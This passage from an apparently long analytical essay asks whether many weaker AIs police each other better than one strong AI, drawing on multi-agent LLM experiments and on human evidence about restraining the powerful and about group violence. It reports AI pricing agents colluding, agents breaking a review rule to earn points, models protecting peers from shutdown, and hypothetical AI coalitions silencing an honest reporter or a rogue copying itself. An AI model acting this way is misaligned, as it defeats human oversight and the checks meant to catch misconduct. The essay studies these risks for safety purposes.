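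Part of the reason seems to be fear of a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that when Fish and colleagues inserted this concern into a model's plans and reran the experiment from that point, prices were significantly higher. In the joining game, only the developer punishes anyone. If members can also punish those that refuse to join, as sellers punish a rival that cuts its price, the developer has to offer a larger reward for reporting.

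In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers and how much they differed from one another. Patient sellers were told to maximise long-term profits, while short-sighted ones considered only the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
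| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient model and a simple program that learns by trial and error | 2% to 8% |

Most of this supports Drexler. Five sellers failed to keep prices high even though they all ran the same model, and pairs with different information or time horizons were worse at it than matched pairs. But adding a third seller raised prices, so one or two extra members may not make collusion harder. Nor did a difference in model size prevent it. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, which suggests that collusion could be easier in a group with one dominant member.

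High prices don't prove that the models have an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that in a true cartel, a seller that undercuts the others can expect them to cut their own prices until undercutting no longer pays. Models might instead charge too much because they have misunderstood the market. In that case, Keppo and colleagues' results would be weaker evidence about whether the number of models and the differences between them prevent deliberate collusion.

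Even if the sellers did collude, AIs in a group face different incentives. A seller that cuts its price immediately takes customers from its rivals, but an AI that refuses to join a plot gains nothing unless the developer rewards the refusal or the AI cares about the outcome. AIs that already share an aim also have less to gain from defecting than competing sellers do.

### Fresh members in an AI collective

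A group of AIs could also stay honest by continually adding new members that haven't had time to go wrong. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a LessWrong post by an employee of the European AI Office giving a personal view, offers such a group as a counterexample to the title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post describes billions of copies of an AI about as clever and decent as a capable human, each running 100 times as fast. Together they would form an *AI collective* that outperformed humanity in science, economics and war, though no single copy could take over the world.

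The developer could therefore test and correct the AI while each copy was still harmless. Once the collective was operating, no copy would run for too long, and newer copies would watch each older one. In a version for simulated human minds, most would have existed for less than a year of subjective time, and all would stop after 20 years. If a faction began building weapons to kill humanity, new members with a fresh commitment against killing would notice and intervene. Each copy could also paraphrase the text it receives slightly differently, so that a message that corrupted one might not corrupt all.

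One reader replied that a society of billions of copies would be so unlike anything in the AI's training that its ideas could change in extreme ways. Language models that talk to one another for long periods already drift into strange subjects. The post's author suggested adding newcomers that read only the last few messages and are told to watch for drift. Another reader answered that this might stop an old idea from taking over, but would favour whichever ideas most easily persuaded newcomers.

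To illustrate this selection with invented numbers, suppose each believer in a harmful idea talks to ten newcomers in the time it has. If the idea convinces 5% of them, each generation of believers is half the size of the last, and the idea dies out. If it convinces 15%, each generation is one and a half times the size of the last, and the idea spreads. A collective may produce thousands of ideas, and only one harmful idea has to be this convincing for its believers to multiply. Because the newcomers are copies, an idea that convinces one is likely to convince many others.

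The newcomers might also be loyal only because they are new. The second reader suggested that the AIs' idea of what is right might change once they had great power and had talked among themselves for a long time. A newcomer would see nothing wrong until it was in the same position, and then it might agree with the others. The post's author concedes that carrying out the plan would be "deeply irresponsible", but doesn't think it is more than 90% likely to fail.

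Cahyono (2026) tested a small version of the problem in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents checked each other's programs under a rule that they could accept the other's work only after seeing a complete record of it. The records were too long to send, so the rule required the agents to reject everything, but they earned points for accepting correct work. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work anyway, Cahyono replaced one agent with another that had no memory of this.

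After the points stopped, the newcomer never broke the rule in any of the three models tested, despite its partner's example. It didn't fully reform the partner, which still broke the rule in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. However, messages between the two were only a few hundred characters long, which left little room for the kind of persuasion the reader feared.

When the points continued, newcomers often joined in breaking the rule. Within five rounds, both agents were again regularly breaking it in half of the runs with one model, in 13 of 15 with another and in all 15 with the third. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer ran a different model. The AI collective would have many newcomers for each older member, so its newcomers might resist better than a single newcomer did. But if the group's work rewards breaking a rule, each newcomer has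 the same reason to break it as the member it replaced.

Cahyono had much more success by removing the reason for breaking the rule. When the agents could send complete records, those that had been colluding read the records and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, with no newcomers watching them.

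## What human societies show about restraining the strong

Experiments on whether AIs restrain one another are recent and small, whereas people have been trying to restrain the strongest among them for as long as there have been human societies. Brin's case for rival AIs relies on that experience. Since machines differ from people, three tests help to decide whether a finding about people also applies to AI:

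1. Does the behaviour come from the situation, or from drives that humans evolved?
2. Does it need members of nearly equal power?
3. Does it need members who are not copies of one another?

Nine people can overpower one because there are more of them, and nine equally strong machines could do the same. But if people resist only because being bossed about makes them angry, machines without that anger may do nothing. A language model might imitate the anger because it learns from human writing, but a developer can't count on that. Giving AIs equal shares of compute makes them equal only at the start, and copies of one model may lack the separate interests that people have.

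### How foragers deal with a bully

People who live by hunting and gathering and often move camp generally have no chief who can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that this isn't for lack of people who want to rule. The weaker members of a band unite to hold down anyone who tries, an arrangement that he had named in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). His examples range from mockery to killing:

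| Sanction | Example |
|---|---|
| Mockery | The Hadza of Tanzania let a would-be chief see that his attempts to make them work for him amused them |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho of North America let a chief they no longer respected keep his title, but ignored his orders |
| Shunning | The Utku, an Inuit band, largely stopped visiting an anthropologist whose outbursts of anger alarmed them |
| Desertion | The Batek of Malaysia moved away from belligerent men |
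| Removal from office | The Assiniboin of North America could overthrow a chief for meanness |
| Execution | The Netsilik Inuit killed a shaman who had begun to dominate them |

Bands also try to prevent anyone from becoming dominant. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a hunter who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he found almost nothing, and the men who help carry it home complain about how thin it is. The owner of the arrow that first hit the animal has the right to share out the meat. The men often trade arrows, so the best hunter doesn't always control the food.

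When a band decides to kill a violent man, it often gives the job to one of his relatives, so that his family has no outsider to take revenge on. The killing is not very difficult. Hadza men own weapons that can bring down large game, and any of them can ambush a man he fears or kill him in his sleep. In a colony of Inuit outcasts, a bully took two other men's wives, and one of the husbands eventually killed him with another man's help.

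Coalitions sometimes fail. One powerful shaman in Greenland killed repeatedly, and his frightened band simply treated him with great respect. Resisting is difficult because whoever objects first may be attacked before anyone else joins in. We can't tell how often coalitions fail, because Boehm used whatever accounts had useful information rather than a systematic sample, and few anthropologists have described such a crisis in detail.

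Boehm's explanation depends partly on evolved drives. He believes that humans have innate tendencies to dominate and to submit, and that they unite because they fear domination and are angered by it. Other anthropologists doubt that humans have an innate drive to dominate. If Boehm is right, a group of AIs would have the strength of numbers but might lack the motive to use it unless training supplied one.

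The arrangement also works only if members have nearly equal power. A forager leader doesn't control the local food supply and usually can't force anyone to follow him. Boehm thinks humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago. After people began to farm, some societies acquired hereditary chiefs, and later kings. In a group of AIs, a member that could accumulate compute might escape the others' control in the same way.

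If the wish to dominate is part of human nature, the people who restrain a bully have it too. They still restrain him, because each of them would rather rule than be ruled. Copies of an AI might restrain one another for the same reason if each wanted power for itself. Copies that all wanted the same change in the world would be more dangerous, because none would mind which of them brought it about.

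### Governments that kill

In larger societies, the strongest party is usually the government. In *R. J. Rummel on Genocide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel treats genocide as a crime of governments, and he counts any ruling authority as a government, including a guerrilla group. His studies of *democide*, or murder by governments, link it to unchecked power.

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) examines 126 internal wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or their rivals committed genocide or *politicide*, the mass killing of political opponents. Harff estimates that nearly 50 such episodes since the Second World War killed between 12 and 22 million noncombatants, more than all the wars of the period.

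Harff used six risk factors to separate the 35 crises that led to mass killing from the 91 that didn't. Her model classified 74% of them correctly, only slightly more than the 72% that someone would get right by always predicting no mass killing, although that prediction would miss all 35 cases.

The political scientist Chad Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a more serious problem. For crises that led to mass killing, Harff had generally used data from the year before the killing began. For the others, she had used data from around the start of the crisis. Nobody could use the model to predict what a new crisis would lead to, because they would have to know in advance when the killing would start. Hazlett corrected this by using data from the year before each crisis began. The table shows how much each of four factors multiplies the odds of mass killing, with the corrected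 figures calculated from his results:

| Risk factor | Harff's model | After Hazlett's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.4 times | 4.6 times |
| Rulers whose ideology justifies persecuting certain groups | 2.6 times | 3.7 times |
| An earlier genocide in the country | 3.4 times | 1.8 times, could be chance |
| Rulers who represent mainly one ethnic group | 2.6 times | 1.6 times, could be chance |

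The other two factors are recent upheaval, which raises the odds, and openness to foreign trade, which lowers them. By the corrected figure for autocracy, if a crisis in a country without an autocratic government had a 20% chance of leading to mass killing, the chance in an autocracy that was otherwise the same would be 53%.

Hazlett wanted to improve forecasts of mass killing, not to prove what causes it, and autocracies may differ from other countries in ways that the model leaves out. Harff acknowledges that some of the death tolls are little more than guesses. Democracies are not entirely safe either. Harff's list includes Sri Lanka, where a politicide in 1989 and 1990 had between 13,000 and 30,000 victims. But similar evidence comes from a wider range of societies, some as small as single villages. According to *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, which draws on anthropologists'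 descriptions of these societies, those with more participatory politics have less internal war.

Harff explains the effect of autocracy by arguing that democratic institutions can stop leaders from taking extreme measures. This restraint comes mainly from the leader's situation, because a leader who needs other people's consent can't act alone, whether that leader is a person or a machine. The institutions don't have to be equally strong. A court has no army, but it can restrain a president as long as soldiers and officials obey its rulings. Similarly, a weak AI could block a stronger one if the computers they run on carried out major actions only with the approval of both.

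However, institutions can restrain a ruler only if their members don't all share his aims. Courts and a parliament run by a dictator's loyal followers restrain him no better than copies of a misaligned AI would restrain one another. A dictator also kills through thousands of people who obey him. The evidence from mass killing therefore supports dividing control much more strongly than it supports simply having more minds.

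### Whether bystanders step in

Even when a group has the power to stop one of its members, each of the others may leave the job to someone else. In 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, an account that researchers have since questioned. The case led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to simulate emergencies in experiments. They found that people are less likely to help when others are present, because each feels less responsible. Many later experiments have confirmed this *bystander effect*.

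A victim may still be safer with more people around, even if each of them is less likely to help. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone bystander helps 80% of the time, while each of five bystanders helps only 30% of the time. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If each helps only 20% of the time, that chance falls to 67%, which is worse than with one bystander. Whether a larger crowd is safer therefore depends on how quickly people's willingness to help falls as the crowd grows.

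In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. On average, nearly four did so. The researchers found no significant difference between the cities, even though people in central Cape Town feel much less safe.

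More bystanders meant a better chance of help. Each additional person multiplied the odds that someone would step in by 1.1, so ten more people multiplied them by about 2.6. If the chance of help started at 80%, ten more bystanders would raise it to 91%.

Philpot and colleagues didn't test whether each person became less willing to help in a larger crowd, so their results don't contradict the classic experiments. They counted all attempts to calm a conflict, including those that failed. Earlier studies had found much less intervention. In one based on official case files, bystanders tried to mediate in only 11% of incidents. Philpot and colleagues think case files and eyewitness observations miss much of what happens. But their own recordings came only from city centres, and conflicts that drew larger crowds may have differed in other ways.

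The bystanders' reasons for helping may not carry over to AI. Philpot and colleagues suggest that bystanders feel empathy with the victim, and that this empathy may have evolved, since other primates also make peace. AI models sometimes act as though they had similar feelings, but in the peer-preservation experiments they did so to protect another AI from shutdown.

The reasons for not helping are more likely to carry over, because they can arise without any human feelings. In a game known as the *volunteer's dilemma*, all n members of a group gain b points if at least one of them reports a rogue, and each member that reports pays a cost of c points. Suppose each stays silent with probability q. A member that reports ends up with b − c points, while one that stays silent can expect

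b(1 − q^(n−1))

because it gains only if at least one of the others reports. If reporting were worth more, every member would report, and if silence were worth more, none would. The members settle into a mixture of the two when both are worth the same, which happens when q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody reports is then

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If reporting costs a tenth of what it gains, the results are:

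| Members who could report | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

In this game, adding members makes it more likely that a rogue goes unreported, the opposite of what the cameras recorded. A developer can avoid the problem by rewarding each report enough to outweigh the downside of reporting, or by making one member responsible for it.

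Street conflicts also involve people of roughly similar strength. Bystanders might be much less willing to face someone they couldn't overpower even together, and the Greenland shaman's band was. Copies would do even worse. If the five bystanders in the earlier example were copies who always made the same decision, all five would help 30% of the time and none would help the other 70%. The victim would be much better off with a single bystander, who helps 80% of the time.

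### One authority over everyone

Foragers avoid having a ruler, but they also have no police. Boehm reports that they kill one another quite often, and that many of the killings arise from quarrels between men over women. One reason is that no one has the authority to stop a heated quarrel, and some people have died trying to intervene. The killer usually moves to another band in case the victim's relatives want revenge.

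A visitor to a small band could easily miss a high homicide rate. Western Europe now has about one homicide a year for every 100,000 people. A band of 30 with a rate a hundred times higher would have one killing about every 33 years, and an anthropologist typically stays for only one or two. A developer who watches a small group of AIs for a short time may similarly miss rare but serious misconduct.

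European history suggests that a single strong authority can reduce violence. According to estimates compiled by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, homicide rates have fallen since the Middle Ages from more than 20 killings a year per 100,000 people to about one. A common explanation is that states acquired a *monopoly of force*. Rulers suppressed private feuds, limited the use of violence to their own officials, and had courts punish killers. People then had less need to take revenge or to strike first out of fear.

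This evidence has weaknesses too. Medieval records are incomplete, and medicine, education and wealth also changed over those centuries, so the state can't explain the whole fall in murders. Governments with a monopoly of force also committed many of the mass killings on Harff's list, so a state strong enough to prevent thousands of murders may also commit a massacre that no individual could have carried out.

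Whether people are safer under such a state depends on how often it kills large numbers of them. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 2,000 homicides a year without a strong state and 100 with one. The state then saves 1,900 lives a year. If it occasionally kills half a million of its own people, it saves more lives than it takes only if this happens less than about once every 260 years. Averaging over centuries makes no sense for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to benefit from the later peaceful years.

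Deterrence depends on an agent's situation, so it could work on any AI that would lose something by being caught. A state keeps order because it is much stronger than any one of its citizens, so deterrence doesn't require equal power. The state can keep order even if its citizens are as alike as copies, provided the police don't share the offenders' aims.

For a group of AIs, the authority could be one very capable AI that polices the rest, but people would then depend on its aims just as they would with one large system. The authority could instead be the developer, if people can reliably shut down any member. The group would then have many weak members under one strong human authority. Modern democracies combine the two approaches in a similar way. The United States Constitution, for example, created a national government but divided its powers among institutions that can obstruct one another.

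### People can't copy themselves

Checks and balances also work because each person is limited. A would-be tyrant has only one body and a few decades of working life, and needs many helpers. Recruiting them takes time, and any of them may refuse, betray the plan or later demand a share of the power. Opponents therefore have many chances to notice and respond.

An AI that can copy itself doesn't need to recruit allies. Suppose one of ten equally capable AIs goes rogue and finds enough unguarded computers to double its number of copies every day. After three days there are eight copies against the other nine AIs, and after four days there are 16. The others could easily have stopped it on the first day if they had noticed. To be safe, they would have to catch every attempt to gain power early, whether by copying or by other means, such as self-improvement.

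Copying has drawbacks that might slow an AI down. Each copy needs hardware and electricity, and copies that sell the same service compete with one another. Copies that care about their own survival might also come to distrust each other as their experiences diverge. These drawbacks would matter most to an AI that wanted wealth or safety for itself, and less to copies that shared an aim.

The objection is less serious while the developer controls the hardware. If each AI system in the group runs on a fixed set of computers and can't start new programs elsewhere, it is limited much as a person is. The group then needs to watch for only a few things, such as unexplained use of computing power. Once a system can rent or steal computers outside the developer's control, human experience with checks and balances is a much poorer guide.

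### Whom the checks protect

Human societies have courts, contracts, markets and elections, but orangutans have gained nothing from them. Property law can stop one company from taking another's forest, but it gives the orangutans that live there no claim to it. They can't vote, sue or trade, and they have no way to threaten anyone who can. In a society of very capable AIs, people might be in the same position, even if no AI dominated the others.

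The same thing has happened among humans. Boehm notes that the citizens of ancient Athens treated one another as equals but kept slaves and gave women almost no rights. Forager bands treat women better, but their equality is mainly between adult men, and husbands often have authority over their wives. In each case, the people who could help restrain the powerful protected themselves, and others benefited much less.

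This objection passes all three tests. It doesn't depend on human emotion, since the members of a group can bargain among themselves and ignore outsiders whether they are humans or AIs. Equal power among the members doesn't protect outsiders, and differences in the members' aims help only if some of those aims include human welfare. Some people protect orangutans because they care about them, and a few aligned AIs might do the same for people.

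People also have more bargaining power than orangutans do, because they build the AIs, own the computers and can switch them off. People can help restrain each AI if it is weak enough for them to understand its work and do without it. Dividing the compute among many AIs helps keep each one at that level, but people may still lose their influence if the AIs become much more capable as a group.

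## What human group violence shows

The last premise of the argument for dividing the compute is that being in a group doesn't make its members behave worse. Human history gives the first reason to doubt this. Few people would kill a stranger on their own, yet armies, militias and mobs have killed millions, and many of the killers had led peaceful lives until then. If AIs are like people in this respect, many weak ones might be more dangerous than one strong one.

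### Homicide, war and genocide

In an ordinary year, homicide kills more people than war. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that homicide killed about 458,000 people in 2021 and usually kills between 400,000 and 450,000 a year. Organised violence, which covers wars, fighting between armed groups and deliberate attacks on civilians, killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). That figure varies widely from year to year. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg counted almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, and Dror Poleg's chart of the Uppsala data shows a recent peak of about 317,000 in 2022.

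The largest wars and genocides are on a different scale. The figures below for Rwanda and the Second World War are rough, and historians' estimates vary widely.

| | Deaths | Equivalent in years of homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide, typical year | 400,000 to 450,000 | 1 |
| Organised violence, 2025 | 244,600 | 0.6 |
| Genocide in Rwanda, about 100 days in 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
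| Second World War | About 60 million | 140 |

If a war as deadly as the Second World War happened once every 140 years, it would kill as many people as all the homicides in between. The worst attacks by one person acting alone have each killed at most a few hundred people. Group violence is less frequent than individual violence, but its worst cases kill far more people, and those cases matter most to a developer worried about catastrophe.

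The two overlap, since UNODC counts many gang killings as homicides. Other homicides are clearly private. UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) estimates that partners or relatives killed about 50,000 women and girls in 2024.

The totals also combine two differences between an army and a lone killer. An army may be more willing to kill, and it is certainly more able to. Only the difference in willingness bears on the premise, because a group of AIs with a fixed compute budget has no more computing power than the large system it replaces. A fair human comparison would require one person as strong as a whole army, and no such person has existed. To find out whether groups make people worse, researchers have to compare groups and individuals that face the same choice.

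### Groups compete harder in the same game

Psychologists make this comparison with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two sides each choose whether to cooperate or compete. In the version that Takemura and Yuki, in *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, used, the payoffs were in these proportions:

| | The other side cooperates | The other side competes |
|---|---|---|
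| You cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| You compete | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the other side does, you earn more in that round by competing. But if both sides compete, each earns 2 instead of 3.

Takemura and Yuki had 160 students at Hokkaido University play ten rounds of a game for money, either one against one or three against three. Before each round, the two players, or one representative of each group, talked for 15 seconds. Each group then had to agree on a choice. The researchers tripled the payoffs for groups so that each person could earn the same amount in both conditions. Individuals competed 26% of the time and groups 50%. In earlier American experiments with the same kind of game, individuals competed 15% of the time on average and groups 51%.

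If the two sides chose independently at the American rates, two individuals would both cooperate in 72% of rounds (0.85²) and two groups in only 24% (0.49²). These percentages are rough because real opponents respond to each other, but they show how mutual cooperation can become much rarer when each side cooperates moderately less often.

The difference isn't peculiar to a few experiments. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive. They attribute this to greater fear, since people expect a group to exploit them, and greater greed. The gap was larger when:

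- the group made one joint decision and its members did not choose separately
- the participants could communicate freely
- the two sides' interests conflicted severely
- the opponent behaved freely or always cooperated, instead of returning whatever treatment it received

In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions* (McGlynn, Harding and colleagues, 2009), individuals played games against other individuals or against groups of two to eight. Games with groups were less cooperative, but games with pairs were as uncooperative as games with groups of eight. If the same held for AIs, going from one system to two would reduce cooperation, but going from two to ten would not reduce it further.

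People seem to become a group in this sense when they share an outcome. In *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, sets of three people competed harder against other sets when the members of each set had a common fate. Whether ten AIs share an outcome could depend on how their developer rewards them. If the developer rewards all ten for a joint result, they resemble a team, and outsiders, including people, are the other side. They are more like ten separate individuals if each is rewarded separately.

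### When teams learn to cooperate

Later experiments by economists give a more favourable picture of groups. In the psychologists' experiments, participants typically faced only one opponent. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023), 104 individuals and 58 two-person teams played a series of matches, each against a new opponent. After every round, the match had a 90% chance of continuing. Opponents couldn't talk to each other.

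Teams cooperated less than individuals at first, as the psychologists would have expected. In the first round of the first match, both sides cooperated in 10.3% of games between teams and 19.2% of games between individuals. By the last match, teams cooperated more, and the figures were 55.2% for teams and 36.5% for individuals. *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Kagel and McGee, 2016) had already found the same reversal in matches of fixed length.

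The teams' change of mind made sense given the payoffs. Each side earned 105 points a round when both cooperated and 75 when both competed, while a side that competed against a cooperator earned 175. A match lasted ten rounds on average. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other side competes, then competes for the rest of the match. A side that always cooperates can expect 1,050 points (10 × 105), while a side that competes from the start can expect 850 (175 + 9 × 75). In their recorded discussions, teams often worked out that cooperation would earn more over the whole match, and tried it for a few rounds in the hope that the other side would follow.

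Discussion also made teams slow to change course. When two teammates disagreed about whether to switch, they kept the existing policy 87% of the time. Teams were therefore better than individuals at keeping cooperation going but worse at escaping mutual competition. When Cooper and Kagel gave players a partner who shared the winnings but had no say, the players behaved much like individuals, so the effect came from deciding together.

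Deciding as a group made these teams better at pursuing their own earnings, which in a long relationship with an equal meant cooperating. So group decisions don't always make people behave worse, but a group facing someone who can't retaliate lacks this reason to cooperate.

Adding separate players is different from enlarging a team. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) changed the number of players while keeping the main payoffs the same, and found that players cooperated less when there were more of them. They attribute this to uncertainty about what so many others will do. The same effect in a group of AIs would have the benefit of making it harder for members to plot against the developer, because plotting also requires cooperation.

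### Attacks that cost the attackers little

Real violence differs from these games because an attacker can get hurt. In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, the anthropologist Richard Wrangham (1999) argues that this risk is why groups kill when individuals don't. According to his *imbalance-of-power hypothesis*, it is enough for a coalition to kill its neighbours that the groups are hostile and one side can sometimes attack the other with impunity. Natural selection then favours a tendency to kill whenever the risk is low enough.

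Suppose that an attacker gains 1 point by removing a rival and loses 20 from a serious injury. In an even fight, with a 20% risk of injury, attacking loses 3 points on average (1 − 0.2 × 20). If eight attackers catch one victim and each has only a 1% risk, each gains 0.8 points on average (1 − 0.01 × 20). The lower risk makes attacking worthwhile, even though the attackers are no more hostile than before.

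Most of the evidence comes from chimpanzees. At Ngogo in Uganda, researchers watched a community of nearly 200 live together for two decades. In 2015 two clusters began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they were separate groups. SciTechDaily's *Largest Known Wild Chimpanzee Community Breaks Apart After Decades of Unity* (2026) reports that the Western group made seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants in the Central group between 2018 and 2024. The attackers had grown up with their victims. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, says in Discover's *A Rare Split of the World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Group* that the chimpanzees reached this point "without language, ethnicity, or ideology".

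The Western chimpanzee cluster was the smaller of the two when the trouble began, according to KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026). Being in the majority doesn't protect a member that the other side catches alone, because the outcome depends on how many are present at the attack.

Killing can also benefit the killers' group. After the Ngogo chimpanzees won territory in earlier fighting with other neighbours, their females had more young and more of the infants survived, according to *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* cites an earlier comparison across research sites, which found that communities with more males kill more often.

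Opportunity is only part of the explanation. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Scientific American's *Why Chimpanzees Kill* reports no clear-cut killings in any of the bonobo communities studied. Among chimpanzees, permanent splits like the one at Ngogo may happen only once in 500 years. *Quitting the hominid fight club*, an opinion piece by a critic of Wrangham, calls the evidence for innate warfare flimsy even in chimpanzees. Human raiders have also taken greater risks than chimpanzees do. Attackers lost 16 of 58 recorded fights between societies in western Alaska, and were usually massacred when they lost.

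The coalitions that kill neighbours work much like the forager coalitions that restrain bullies. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* explains that executions within a band carry little risk for the killers partly because its members agree beforehand on who should die. An executioner who acts without that agreement may become the next victim. The same kind of agreement that lets a group restrain a tyrant would also let it kill a harmless man whom the others disliked. Similarly, nine AIs able to shut down a rogue tenth could just as easily shut down an honest one that was about to report them.

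### Larger mobs and crueller killings

The psychologist Brian Mullen (1986) used newspaper reports of 60 lynchings in the United States to study whether being in a larger crowd makes people more cruel. He found that the more a mob outnumbered its victims, the worse its atrocities, which included burning and mutilation. He proposed that people in a large majority pay less attention to themselves and so stop measuring their conduct against their own standards. In 2007, Leader, Mullen and Abrams studied photographs as well as newspaper reports and again found greater atrocity where mobs were larger relative to their victims.

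The causation may run partly the other way, because the prospect of a spectacle drew crowds. In Waco, Texas, in 1916, some 10,000 people watched a mob torture and burn Jesse Washington, a Black teenager, and many had come to see it. Newspapers may also have exaggerated the crowds and the cruelty in the most notorious cases. And the samples include only lynchings, not crowds that a sheriff talked into going home, so the data can't show whether a larger crowd was more likely to lynch anyone in the first place.

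Mullen's explanation is one of several theories of *deindividuation*, the loss of a sense of oneself in a crowd. Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (1998) combined the results of 60 studies and found weak support for these theories. Anonymity and large numbers only slightly affected whether people broke general social norms. People in those conditions tended instead to follow the norms of the particular situation. A crowd at a religious festival can be as large and anonymous as a lynch mob and still be gentle, because its members expect gentleness of one another. Ritchey and Ruback's (2018) study of lynchings in Georgia also emphasised the norms of the situation.

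If Postmes and Spears are right, being in a large group makes people follow the local standard more closely, whatever it is, rather than releasing some hidden savagery. For a developer, the danger would then depend on what the group's members consider normal there, not on the group's size.

### Ordinary people under orders

The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. Most were middle-aged and from Hamburg, many were working-class, and few had been chosen for fanaticism. At the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, their commander told them they were to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the rest of the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. By the end of 1943 the unit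 had shot at least 38,000 Jews and helped send about 45,000 more to the Treblinka death camp.

Browning relied mainly on statements that about 125 men gave to investigators in the 1960s. He estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the shooting evaded it or asked to stop once it had started. They were insulted but not seriously punished, so fear of the authorities can't explain why the others kept shooting. Browning attributes much of the men's participation to conformity, since refusing meant leaving an ugly task to their comrades and seeming to reproach them. Solomon Asch's and Stanley Milgram's experiments on social pressure are also relevant here. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same unit, argued that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. The statements can't fully settle this, since men under investigation had reason to conceal any such hatred.

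In Rwanda, the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers for *The Order of Genocide* (2006). Most described decent relations with their Tutsi neighbours before 1994. The reasons they gave most often were pressure from other Hutus, including threats of fines or violence, and fear of the Tutsi-led rebel army after the president's assassination. These men also had reason to blame others, but as in Browning's account, many seem to have joined without any strong wish to kill.

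Elsewhere, Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the genocide, or 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men. A small armed minority did a disproportionate share of the killing. So even in one of the most intense mass killings on record, most of the men the organisers tried to recruit did not kill anyone.

### Leaders and followers

Those who think many AIs are safer can reply that most groups are never violent. Almost everyone belongs to a family, and most people to a workplace, a congregation or a club, and hardly any of these groups ever kills anyone. This is hard to explain if being in a group is itself what corrupts people.

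They can also point out that the orders came from leaders. The leaders of the Nazi state, not the policemen at Józefów, chose the policy of mass murder, and it reached the battalion through a chain of command. In Rwanda, a small circle of hardliners took control after the assassination and used the army, the radio and local officials to spread the killing. Like the earlier evidence on governments, these cases count at least as strongly against concentrated power as against groups.

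Both sides are partly right, because a leader supplies the aim and his followers supply the means. One large system would have both, with no followers who might refuse. A group of AIs has members that might refuse, but Browning's evidence shows that refusal may achieve little. The men who stepped out at Józefów saved nobody, because the killing could go ahead without them.

Suppose each of ten members independently goes along with a harmful order 85% of the time, about the rate in the battalion. If the order needs any five of them, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. If it needs all ten, it succeeds only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). Copies would all comply or all refuse, so the order would succeed 85% of the time in either case.

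A developer can also rebuild the chain of command without meaning to. If one AI assigns the work and the others have learned to carry out whatever it assigns, the group has a leader, and a faulty leader can misdirect the rest.

### Which of these dangers need human nature

AIs may not share all the motives behind human violence. Revenge and loyalty to kin drive feuds and many raids between foraging bands, but an AI has no kin to avenge, unless its training has taught it to act as though it did. Mullen's account of mobs depends on how human attention works, so it may not apply to AIs. Wildschut and colleagues explain competition between groups by fear and greed, though a shared reward might lead a team of AIs to exploit outsiders without either feeling. Obedience in Battalion 101 rested partly on comradeship, but developers train AI models to follow instructions, which may be enough to make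 them obey without it.

Wrangham's mechanism requires the fewest assumptions. A coalition with a motive to remove a rival gains by doing so if the risk is low, whether its members are apes, people or machines. Wrangham gives an evolutionary explanation, but weighing risks against gains doesn't depend on evolution. The coalition still needs a motive, as the evidence from bonobos suggests. A misaligned AI might have one if another AI in its group, or a human supervisor, stood in the way of its goal.

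The other two tests give less reassuring results. Restraint works best among members who are roughly equal and aren't copies, but group violence requires neither condition. Attacks are easiest when power is unequal, and a coalition of copies would have no reluctant members to persuade. A group in which one member had become more powerful than the rest, or in which most members were copies, would therefore lose much of the protection that human societies get from numbers, while the danger of group violence would remain.

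## What social pressure does to members of a group

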